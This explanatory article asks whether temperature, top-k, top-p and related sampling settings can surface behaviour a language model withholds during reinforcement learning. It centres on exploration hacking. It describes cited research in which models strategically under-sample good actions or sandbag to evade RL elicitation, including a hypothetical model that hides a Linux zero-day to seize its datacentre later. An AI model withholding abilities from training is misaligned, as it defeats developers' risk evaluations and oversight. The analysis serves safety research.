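# Can sampling settings reach behaviour that a language model gives almost no probability?

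## The argument and the background it needs

Sampling settings control how a program picks the next piece of text from the probabilities a language model computes. Temperature, the best known, makes the choice more or less random, while top-k and top-p limit it to the most probable candidates. Developers choose these settings both for ordinary use of a model and for training it by reinforcement learning. During this training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the better-scoring attempts more probable.

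Reinforcement learning works only on attempts that occur. If a model can do something but does it with almost no probability, no attempt would contain the behaviour and no score would ever favour it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies use reinforcement learning to bring out dangerous abilities before they release a model. If an ability stays hidden through such training, the resulting estimate of risk is too low. More random sampling looks like an obvious remedy. Whether it works is mostly a question of probability theory, but it also depends on some facts about training.

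### From logits to the probability of an output

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and −6. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.39 and 0.0025, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of roughly 88%, 12% and 0.004%. The last token would come up about once in 25,000 draws. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three would leave them unchanged. The first logit is 10 higher than the last, which makes the first token exp(10), or about 22,000, times as probable as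 the last.

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and has the model compute fresh logits for the next position. The probability of a complete output y, made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, given a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If an output has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, the whole output has a probability of less than 1%. The exact wording of any long output is therefore improbable. The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that show it.

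The policy, written π, is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define it in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* as a map from a prompt to a distribution over responses. A rollout is one complete output drawn from the policy during training.

The support of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability when the logits are finite, because the exponential function is always positive. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, the support therefore includes every finite output that the generation rules permit. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same fact and considers what a model can solve with a large but finite amount of computing.

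That practical version is the effective support, which is the set of outputs likely to appear within a given number of rollouts. If one rollout shows a behaviour with probability s, then n independent rollouts contain it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. When s is far below 1/n, this probability is roughly n times s, so the behaviour usually doesn't appear. Wu and colleagues compute s under whatever temperature and truncation are being used. Changing these settings is an attempt to raise s without changing the model.

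### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a policy on examples generated by its current version or a very recent one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common on-policy method for language models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes GRPO and a later variant, DAPO, as the usual choices for training mathematical reasoning.

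GRPO takes a prompt and draws a group of N rollouts from the policy. A reward function gives each rollout a number, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each rollout then receives an advantage, which measures how it did relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_N)) / std(r₁, …, r_N)

In this formula, rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. When the reward depends only on the final result, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by shifting probabilities, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

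If one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. A single success among many failures therefore pushes the model strongly towards whatever that rollout did. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes every advantage zero. Only the penalty for drift then remains in the objective, as Jang and colleagues note. The same thing happens when all 16 are right.

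*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such a unanimous group a "silent group". The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and keeps sampling other prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. This saves computation but doesn't help find a success on a prompt where the policy never succeeds. Another variant scores each rollout against a fixed constant, so that a group of failures does produce an update. That update lowers the probability of the failed rollouts, and since probabilities must sum to one, the probability of some other outputs rises. The update doesn't indicate which of those alternatives would have earned a reward.

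A group can also have unequal rewards and still lack the behaviour developers want. Suppose an excellent solution earns 1 and a passable one 0.5, but the policy produces only passable solutions and failures. Training then reinforces the passable ones. The average reward rises, which looks like success, even though the data never include an excellent solution.

### Exploration hacking

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying enough different actions to discover which ones earn high reward. Exploration hacking is when a model strategically alters what it tries during training to influence how the training changes it. In the central version, which Greenblatt (2025) describes in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking*, an AI intentionally puts very low probability on actions that would perform well, so that training never samples and reinforces them.

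The formal definition in Jang and colleagues has two conditions. The first is systematic under-sampling, which means that on a non-negligible share of the training prompts, the policy almost never generates the outputs that a successfully trained policy would generate with high probability. The rollouts rarely include those outputs, so the update gets almost no signal towards producing them.

The second condition is latent capability, meaning that the model could produce those outputs. Jang and colleagues propose two signs of this, both heuristics that they say could be improved. The first is that the model readily produces the outputs when given a prompt of similar meaning. The second is that some small change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would make it produce them on the original prompts. Without this condition, the definition would cover every model that fails to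 learn a hard task. A model that can't produce the outputs and one that withholds them can have the same flat reward curve, and the GRPO formula does not distinguish them.

Sandbagging, a related term, usually means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. Exploration hacking can be a way to sandbag when the evaluation includes reinforcement learning, but it can also have other aims, such as preserving a preference that training would otherwise change. The same team created test cases by fine-tuning models to underperform on chosen tasks, and some of these models kept their abilities hidden through later reinforcement learning.

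Shlegeris and Stastny (2025), in Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, illustrate the mechanism with an example. A model has read the Linux kernel's source code during its initial training and discovered a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. Its developers then use reinforcement learning to train it to break into a Linux machine, rewarding it when it gets in. The model reasons that the flaw would be more useful to it later, perhaps for gaining control of its own datacentre, and so never mentions it. They write that training "will effectively do nothing", because as long as this reasoning is reliable, no rollout contains the flaw and using it is never rewarded.

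The example is hypothetical and assumes a model that has its own aims, knows about its training and can act consistently on both. The effect on training requires less, since any cause that keeps the behaviour's probability low enough would produce the same rollouts.

### Four premises

The argument is that sampling settings cannot bring out a withheld behaviour, meaning one that the model can produce but gives almost no probability in the current context.

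1. Sampling settings only reweight what the policy has already ranked, and they do so without regard to reward.
2. A behaviour whose probability stays far below one divided by the number of rollouts will almost certainly not turn up in them.
3. A strategic policy can keep a behaviour's probability that low at every usable setting.
4. Reinforcement learning reinforces only what the rollouts contain.

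If all four hold, the developers can't reach the behaviour with any settings they try. This conclusion applies to training on the model's own outputs. Shlegeris and Stastny think that if good demonstrations from humans or other models exist, it is straightforward to train the underperformance away, because the model's behaviour then no longer determines what goes into the data.

There is little dispute that the first premise holds for temperature, top-k and top-p, which act on the probabilities at each token before the finished output's reward is known. But the premise supports the argument less than it may seem to. A setting that doesn't depend on reward may still make a rare token a thousand times more common, which would help find a withheld behaviour that begins with that token. Jang and colleagues also list entropy bonuses among the usual tools for exploration. These are extra terms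 in the training objective that favour a more random policy. Because they change the policy, the premise doesn't cover them.

The second premise is arithmetic, and the open question is which number of rollouts to use. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, describes a training run that gives an idea of the range. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question at temperature 1, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The run went through its question set only 1.6 times, so each question got about 26 rollouts on average. A behaviour that could appear under any prompt therefore has millions of chances to do so, while one that helps with a single question has a few dozen.

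Researchers who study exploration hacking have mixed views on the third premise. Shlegeris and Stastny expect that a model can avoid the rewarded action even under substantial randomness in a case like the Linux flaw. But they also think high-temperature sampling might produce a better action by accident when it closely resembles the poor one the model was going to take. Greenblatt adds that the model must avoid good actions reliably. If training reinforces a single good rollout, the update might also make the model more likely to show other behaviour it was withholding, which training could then reinforce. How far such an update would generalise is an empirical question, and he reports no firm answer.

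The argument also depends partly on the word "usable". At a high enough temperature any token can appear, but so can nonsense. In a later stage of training, the DeepSeek team lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text. A policy that withholds something therefore only needs to keep withholding it at temperatures where the rest of the output is still coherent, and that limit varies with the model and the task.

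Researchers have studied the fourth premise the most, nearly always in models that fail because they lack skill. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks that require combining several simple operations. Models that performed each operation reliably on its own could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning when no rollout contained a complete solution. A modest amount of direct training on combinations, enough to make complete solutions appear sometimes, led to large gains. This is close to a direct test of the premise, though on a small scale.

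A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. Foster and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probabilities that the best policy and the starting model give to the same response. If the best policy nearly always gives a response that the starting model gives once in a million draws, the coefficient is about a million. For a simplified class of policies, they prove that the number of samples any algorithm in their framework must draw grows at least in proportion to this coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on the reward scale and the penalty for drift. This lower bound applies to computation, and algorithms that seek out novel responses can still need far fewer graded answers. Foster and colleagues present one such algorithm, SpannerSampling, which is subject to the same bound but runs efficiently as long as the coefficient is not too large. Under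 further assumptions, exploring token by token also reduces the computation needed.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a divided literature, in which some researchers find that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the starting model already does, while others report real gains beyond it. Wu and colleagues found both, though gains beyond the starting model were the exception. They sampled models before and after reinforcement learning, often thousands of times per question, and recorded which questions each could solve at least once. After reinforcement learning, one model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions that its predecessor had never solved in those samples, but failed to solve 175 that its predecessor had.

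*KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, offers stronger-sounding evidence for expansion. After a round of training, the model solved some training prompts on which the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. But 16 failures don't show much about any one prompt, since they are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 17%. The model can also improve on a prompt without ever succeeding on it during training, because it uses the same weights for every prompt and what it learns from one can carry over to another. The strict form of premise 4 leaves out this possibility.

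A second route is to reward partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model had about a 0.5% chance of producing a target text, and training failed when only the complete text earned a reward. When the reward also credited partial progress, the model learned to match the target nearly half the time. On a mathematics task, rewards that grew with each correct step raised the rate of exact matches above 90%. At each stage, the rollouts contained what training reinforced, so the premise holds only if "what the rollouts contain" means fragments of a behaviour rather than the whole. To use such a reward for the Linux flaw, developers would have to recognise the first steps of an attack they have never seen, and the model would have to take those steps sometimes.

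## What temperature, top-k and top-p do to the probabilities

The first premise is that sampling settings only reweight what the policy has already ranked. To check this, we can look at a single step of generation, in which the program draws one token. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that this draw is the only source of randomness when a model writes text. Temperature, top-k and top-p all act after the model has computed its logits and before the program picks a token.

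### Temperature keeps the ranking

Temperature divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 these are the policy's own probabilities. When one token's probability is divided by another's, the sum cancels:

pᵢ(T) / pⱼ(T) = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T)

Odds of 10,000 to 1 at T = 1 therefore become 100 to 1 at T = 2 and 10 to 1 at T = 4.

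*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four tokens, each representing a possible next action by an AI customer-support agent. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 to 2 increases the probability of a denial from 0.1% to 1.9% to 7.9% and reduces the probability of looking up the order from 87% to 64% to 45%.

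As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so programs treat this case separately. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, switches to greedy decoding when the temperature is below 0.00001.

Temperature divides every logit by the same positive number, so it never changes the ranking of the tokens. This limits how probable a low-ranked token can become. If a token has rank r and probability p, the r − 1 tokens above it each have a probability of at least p, so the r tokens together have at least r times p. Probabilities sum to one, so p is at most 1/r. Since a token keeps its rank at every temperature, no temperature can give the 1,000th-ranked token a probability above 0.1%.

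A rare token also doesn't necessarily keep gaining as the temperature rises. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating it gives

d ln pᵢ / dT = (z̄ − zᵢ) / T²

where z̄ is the average logit, with each token weighted by its current probability. A small increase in T therefore helps exactly those tokens whose logits are below this average. At low temperatures the average is close to the top logit, so nearly every other token gains. As T rises, the average falls towards the plain mean over the whole vocabulary, and a token starts to lose probability once the average has dropped below its own logit. In the limit of infinite temperature, all tokens are equally probable.

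### Truncation sets probabilities to exactly zero

The other rules choose a set S of permitted tokens and discard the rest. The probabilities of the survivors are then scaled up so that they sum to one again:

qᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of pⱼ over all j in S) if i is in S, and qᵢ = 0 otherwise

Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used k = 10 and tuned the temperature for each model. They explain that sampling from the whole vocabulary can introduce very unlikely words, which damage the rest of the story because the model has not seen such mistakes in training.

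A fixed k doesn't suit every context, because sometimes hundreds of next words would be sensible and sometimes only one would. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to deal with this. Their rule adds up probabilities from the top of the ranking until the total reaches p, then discards the remaining tokens. The set S, which they call the nucleus, usually contains between one and a thousand tokens, and it is smaller when the probability is concentrated on a few of them. They attribute the incoherence of untruncated sampling to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often.

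Two newer rules compare each token with the most probable one. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. *Turning Up the Heat*, the 2024 paper that introduced it, presents the rule as a way to make high temperatures usable for exploration. Top-nσ keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the largest logit.

Unlike temperature, truncation changes the support. A token outside S has a probability of exactly zero, so it can never be sampled in that context. Lowering k or p can only remove tokens from S, so it cannot make any new output possible.

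Top-k and top-p make the tokens they keep more probable, all by the same factor. With top-p, this factor is small at the usual settings. The kept tokens have a total probability of at least p before rescaling, so the factor is at most 1/p, or about 1.05 for p = 0.95. Top-k has no such limit, because when a high temperature is applied first, the top k tokens may have only a tiny share of the total probability.

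Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) show in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* why it is hard to remove only invalid tokens, meaning those with zero probability in the true distribution of the text the model imitates. A rule that discards all tokens below some threshold of model probability can guarantee that every token it keeps is valid, but it necessarily discards some valid tokens too. Their alternative doesn't rely on a threshold and instead identifies valid tokens using a known source of error in how models compute softmax. This method corrects mistakes in the model's estimates and was not designed for tokens that a policy has deliberately made improbable.

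### The order of temperature and truncation

If the set S is fixed, applying temperature before or after truncation gives the same result, because the surviving tokens have probabilities proportional to exp(zᵢ/T) either way. The order matters only when temperature affects which tokens are in S.

La Rosa (2026) explains in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that temperature does not change S, the set of tokens that survive the cut, under top-k or top-nσ. Top-k depends on the ranking of the tokens, which temperature leaves the same. Top-nσ depends on the distances between logits relative to their standard deviation, and temperature scales both by the same factor. But top-p and min-p choose S from the probabilities, so raising the temperature before the cut flattens the probabilities and lets more tokens survive.

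| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Does heating first enlarge the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable | No |
| Top-p | The smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches p | Yes |
| Min-p | Those with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability | Yes |
| Top-nσ | Those within n standard deviations of the largest logit | No |

Inference engines differ in whether they apply temperature before or after truncation. The vLLM documentation gives the order as temperature, min-p, top-k and top-p, and then the draw. *Sampling parameters*, the documentation of another engine, also puts temperature first. Debian's manual page for *llama-server*, the server program of the engine llama.cpp, lists the truncation rules first and temperature last. Its defaults are a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05, all active at once. Google Cloud's *content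 generation parameters* explains top-p with tokens A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A top-p of 0.5 excludes C, and the model then uses temperature to choose between A and B, which suggests that truncation comes first there as well.

The same two settings can thus have different effects in different programs. La Rosa found that reversing the order of temperature and truncation changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points on seven models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1.3 and a top-p of 0.95, Llama-3.1-8B answered 16% of the questions from a multiple-choice benchmark correctly when temperature came first and 37.5% when truncation did. Truncating first removed more of the tail, which improved the answers but can also remove rare tokens that developers want to see.

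### A withheld token among 100,000 others

To see how the rules interact, suppose that at one position the policy's top token has a logit of 0 and the withheld token has a logit of −18. Another 100,000 tokens, which would make no sense there, have logits of −20 each. This vocabulary size is realistic, since Hydari and Iqbal put the usual range at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The withheld token ranks second, even though its logit gap, the difference between its logit and the top one, is 18.

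| Temperature | Top token | All junk tokens together | Withheld token | Withheld token with top-k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.5 | 86% | 14% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 18% | 82% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 0.007% | 99.99% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 14% |

At T = 1 the withheld token comes up about once in 66 million draws. Doubling the temperature raises this to about once in 45,000, but more heat soon stops helping. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the withheld token's own term shows why:

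p = 1 / (exp(18/T) + 1 + 100,000 · exp(−2/T))

The first term in the denominator comes from the top token and the last from the junk tokens. The first term is enormous at low temperatures. Raising the temperature shrinks it but also increases the last term, because the junk tokens gain even faster than the withheld token.

By the derivative above, the withheld token's probability peaks when the average logit has fallen to −18. This happens at a temperature of roughly 2.15, where the top token has about 10% of the probability and the junk about 90%. The peak probability is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about once in 44,000 draws. Raising the temperature alone makes the token 1,500 times as common, but about nine out of ten draws at this position then produce junk.

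Junk at this rate would ruin most rollouts long before they earned a reward. Even at T = 1.5, where the junk's share is 14%, a run of fifty positions like this one would contain no junk only about once in 1,800 attempts. Real models have many positions where the junk is further below the top, so they can tolerate more heat than this suggests, but the pattern is similar. La Rosa gave three models grade-school word problems without any truncation:

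| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.7 | At T = 1.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 69% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92% | 77% | 8% |

Some models fail at much lower temperatures. Six of the thirteen that La Rosa tested on the multiple-choice benchmark lost between 17 and 38 points when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The losses came mainly from answers that ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. He reproduces two such answers, which begin with sensible reasoning and then become strings of unrelated words. Holtzman and colleagues describe a similar process in the older model GPT-2, where unlikely tokens create a context that the model has trouble recovering from. La Rosa's main tests had extended reasoning switched off, and all his models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so larger models may tolerate higher temperatures.

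In the example, top-k with k = 2 removes every token except the top one and the withheld one, so raising the temperature shifts probability only from the first to the second. At T = 10 the withheld token's probability is exp(−1.8) / (1 + exp(−1.8)), or 14%, which is more than 6,000 times the highest probability it can reach through temperature alone. At the same temperature, its probability falls to 2.6% with k = 40, 0.12% with k = 1,000 and 0.0012% without truncation. With k = 1 its probability is zero, because only the top token is kept.

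Top-p is far less useful. At T = 1 the top token has more than 95% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps that token and removes the withheld one. If temperature comes first, the withheld token returns once T exceeds about 1.38, when the top token's share falls below 95%. But most of the junk returns too, and the 1/p limit makes the withheld token at most 5% more probable than with temperature alone. If truncation comes first, as in llama.cpp, it leaves only the top token, so the withheld token has zero probability at every T.

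Min-p depends even more on the order. With the fraction set to 0.05 and temperature applied first, a token is kept if its logit gap is at most 3.0 times T. Between temperatures of about 6.0 and 6.7, this keeps the withheld token and excludes the junk tokens. At T = 6.5, the withheld token has a probability of 5.9%. At T = 7, the junk tokens are kept too, and the withheld token's probability drops to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. If truncation is applied first, its probability is zero at all of these temperatures. Developers who didn't know the logits could find this narrow range only by luck or by trying many temperatures.

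### What heat and a small k cost elsewhere

The 14% applies to one position, but a program normally uses the same settings for the whole output. At T = 10 with k = 2, a runner-up with a logit gap of 18 is chosen about one time in seven, and one with a smaller gap is chosen more often. If no gap in a 500-token output exceeds 18, the output will contain at least 70 runners-up on average. Some would be harmless synonyms, but others would be wrong digits in sums or wrong word endings.

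Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested top-k at high temperatures in *Min-k Sampling*, though with k = 20 rather than 2. On grade-school word problems, the accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B fell from 75% at T = 1 to 54% at T = 2 and 10% at T = 3. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell much less, from 93% at T = 1 to 79% at T = 5. At T = 10, both models scored zero on all four benchmarks. A smaller k would let in fewer bad tokens, but these results give little reason to expect coherent text at T = 10.

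Some rules do keep text coherent at that temperature. With top-nσ, LLaMA-3-8B still solved 74% of the word problems at T = 10, and with Min-k, the rule that Ding and colleagues propose, it solved 75%. Min-k finds the steepest drop in the sorted list of logits, giving more weight to drops near the top, and removes every token below it. In the example the steepest drop is from 0 to −18, so Min-k keeps only the top token. Top-nσ with n = 1, the setting in these tests, also removes the withheld token, because it would keep that token only if the standard deviation of the logits were at least 18, and in the example it is below 0.1.

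Both rules make high temperatures safe by removing tokens far below the top token, including the withheld one. Ding and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that aggressive truncation by any method might remove the correct token when it is a piece of very rare knowledge with a probability no different from noise.

A program could avoid much of the damage by using T = 10 and k = 2 at a single position and ordinary settings everywhere else. But it would have to choose the right position, and a behaviour that takes several improbable tokens would need this to work several times.

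### Rank sets the ceiling

Top-k works so well in the example because the withheld token is in second place. More generally, if a token has rank r and there are no ties, top-k with k = r keeps that token and the r − 1 tokens above it. As the temperature rises, the probability of each of these r tokens approaches 1/r.

Combining temperature with the truncation rules described above cannot raise a token's probability above 1/r, where r is its rank. Each rule keeps tokens from the top of the ranking downwards, so if the token survives, the r − 1 tokens above it survive too, and the proof of the bound still applies. The highest probability that developers can give the token at one position therefore depends only on its rank, though its original probability determines how high the temperature must be to approach that limit.

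If the withheld token had a logit of −60 but still ranked second, its probability at T = 1 would be about 9 × 10⁻²⁷, so in practice it would never appear in ordinary sampling. With k = 2 and T = 60, its probability would be 27%.

If the token's logit is instead −22, 4 lower than in the original example and just below the junk, its probability at T = 1 is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, only about 55 times lower. But its rank drops from 2 to 100,002. Any top-k that keeps it also keeps all the junk, so no setting can raise its probability above 1 in 100,002, or about 0.001%, compared with 50% in the original example.

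If a model gives a token an extremely low probability but still ranks it near the top, sampling at a high temperature with a small k can still produce it. Ranking the token below thousands of ordinary tokens prevents this much more reliably, even if its probability at T = 1 hardly changes.

Developers who suspect a model might produce a particular token can check its probability and rank without sampling it. vLLM can return log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position, and by default it computes them before applying temperature or truncation. Developers need to know which token to look for and have a text that would lead up to it.

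### How far the first premise holds

For single tokens, the premise is right about the ranking. Under any combination of temperature and these truncation rules, a token's new probability is either zero or proportional to its old one raised to the power 1/T. Reward plays no part in this, so two tokens with the same logit get the same treatment (unless a cut-off falls between them), even if one leads to a correct solution and the other to nonsense. Raising the temperature also shrinks the withheld token's advantage over the junk tokens. In the example, the withheld token is 7.4 times as probable as any one junk token at T = 1, but only 1.2 times as probable at T = 10.

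The word "only" is more doubtful. Top-k with k = 2 and T = 10 raised the withheld token's probability from one in 66 million to one in seven, a factor of more than nine million, without changing its rank. A change that large can determine whether a token ever appears in training. The premise therefore doesn't show that sampling settings are too weak to reach withheld behaviour. Whether they can reach it depends on the token's rank, how many improbable tokens the behaviour needs and how much the settings damage the rest of the output.

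Temperature preserves the ranking of tokens at each step, but it can change the ranking of complete outputs because it acts on one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 90% or B with a probability of 10%. Ten equally probable endings can follow A, so each complete output that starts with A has a probability of 9%. Two endings can follow B, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the likelier output that starts with B has a probability of 8% and ranks below all ten that start with A. At T = 2, the odds of A against B fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the odds between the two endings after B fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. Each output that starts with A now has a probability of 7.5%, while the likelier output that starts with B has a probability of 16.7% and ranks first.

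Inference engines also offer settings that do change the ranking of tokens. Both vLLM and llama.cpp let developers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of a chosen token. Adding 18 to the withheld token's logit would make it equal to the top token's and give the withheld token a probability of about 50% at T = 1. Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, which can also change the ranking. Like temperature, these settings don't take reward into account, but a logit bias lets developers use what they already know about the behaviour. If the behaviour were exploiting an unknown security flaw, they wouldn't know which tokens to favour.

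Banning a token requires less knowledge, because the program would not need to know what the withheld token was. vLLM can ban chosen words, and it applies the ban before the temperature. If a program banned the top token at the position in the example, the withheld token would move into first place. At T = 1 it would still come up only about once in 13,500 draws, because of the 100,000 junk tokens just below it. Lowering the temperature would now help, whereas before the ban it helped to raise it. At T = 0.1 the withheld token's probability would be 99.98%, and greedy decoding would choose it every time. However, the program would have to ban the top token at the right position, and the method would fail if any other token ranked between the banned token and the withheld one.

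## One withheld token and a whole withheld behaviour

Temperature acts on each token separately, so its effect on a whole behaviour depends on why the behaviour is rare. The behaviour may depend on one token that the policy almost never picks. Its small probability may also be the product of several mildly unlikely choices, or the sum of the probabilities of many outputs that are each rarer still. Behaviours that are equally rare at T = 1 can therefore differ in probability by a factor of about 200 at T = 2.

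### Three behaviours at one in 100 million

Suppose a policy withholds three behaviours, and each has a probability of 10⁻⁸ at T = 1.

The single-fork behaviour depends on one token with a probability of 10⁻⁸. Once the program has drawn that token, the rest of the behaviour is almost certain to follow. Researchers use the term "forking token" for a token that largely decides the rest of an output.

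The eight-step behaviour needs eight particular choices. Each has a probability of 10%, and the only alternative has 90%. None of the choices is unusual, but the probability of making all eight is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸.

The thousand-route behaviour can begin with any of 1,000 tokens at the same position. Each has a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and almost always leads to the behaviour.

For simplicity, suppose there are no junk tokens and one ordinary token has all the remaining probability at each fork. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds between any two tokens. The single-fork token's odds go from 1 in 10⁸ to 1 in 10⁴. Each choice in the eight-step behaviour goes from 10% to 25%, because odds of 9 to 1 against become 3 to 1 against, so the probability of all eight choices is 0.25⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The probability of each of the thousand routes rises to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, for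 a total of roughly 0.3%.

| Temperature | Single-fork | Eight-step | Thousand-route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.5 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 1% | 0.03% | 64% |
| Infinite | 50% | 0.4% | 99.9% |

At T = 2, the thousand-route behaviour would appear about once in 320 rollouts, the single-fork behaviour once in 10,000 and the eight-step behaviour once in 65,536. Raising the temperature helps most where a single choice is extremely improbable. A token with probability 10⁻⁸ becomes 10,000 times as likely, while a token with probability 10% becomes only 2.5 times as likely. Across eight such 10% tokens, the combined gain is still only about 1,500 times.

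These numbers also depend on the probabilities of the tokens competing with the withheld ones. If the other 90% at each of the eight steps were split evenly among nine tokens, all ten tokens would have a probability of 10%, and the behaviour's probability would stay at 10⁻⁸ at any temperature. The thousand routes raise the total only if they separate at the improbable step. If they all began with the same token at 10⁻⁸ and separated afterwards, the total at T = 2 would be 10⁻⁴, the same as for a single route.

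The tokens after the fork also affect how often the complete behaviour appears. Suppose the single-fork token must be followed by 500 more tokens, each with a probability of 99.99%, and that any departure spoils the behaviour. At T = 1, the continuation succeeds 95% of the time. At T = 2, each of those tokens has a probability of about 99.0%, and the continuation succeeds only 0.7% of the time. Raising the temperature for the whole output makes the complete behaviour about 70 times as common, although it makes the fork token 10,000 times as common.

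### Which of them survive top-p

At T = 1, a top-p of 0.95 removes the single-fork token and all thousand routes, because the ordinary token has far more than 95% of the probability at both forks. The eight-step behaviour remains possible, because the ordinary token has only 90% at each step, so top-p must also keep the other token to reach 95%. A top-p of 0.95 keeps any token with a probability above 5%, because the tokens ranked above it total less than 95%.

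Doubling the temperature before applying top-p doesn't make the other two behaviours possible, because the ordinary token still has 99.99% of the probability at the single fork and 99.7% where the thousand routes begin. Some of the routes become possible above a temperature of about 2.6, and the single-fork token does above about 6.3. If top-p is applied first, neither is possible at any temperature. So the behaviour that gains least from a higher temperature is the only one that top-p leaves possible at moderate temperatures.

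Even the eight-step behaviour disappears at some ordinary settings. The experiments in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* mostly use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 in vLLM, which applies temperature first. If two tokens start at 10% and 90%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 2.5% and 97.5%. The likelier token then exceeds the 95% threshold by itself, so top-p removes the other one, and all three behaviours would have a probability of exactly zero. At the same top-p, the eight-step behaviour becomes possible again above a temperature of about 0.75.

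### The combination lock

The eight-step behaviour resembles the combination lock, a standard example in reinforcement learning theory. An agent chooses one of A actions at each of H steps and earns a reward only at the end, if every choice was right. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 1/Aᴴ. With ten actions and eight steps, that is once in 100 million attempts, and with sixteen steps it is once in 10¹⁶. More randomness can't help, because the agent is already acting completely at random.

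A methodical agent needs far fewer attempts if it can tell whether it has advanced. It tries the actions at the first step until one works, remembers that action and moves on to the next step. It needs at most ten attempts per step, or 80 in total. This maximum grows with H times A instead of Aᴴ, so theorists use the example to distinguish deliberate exploration from added noise.

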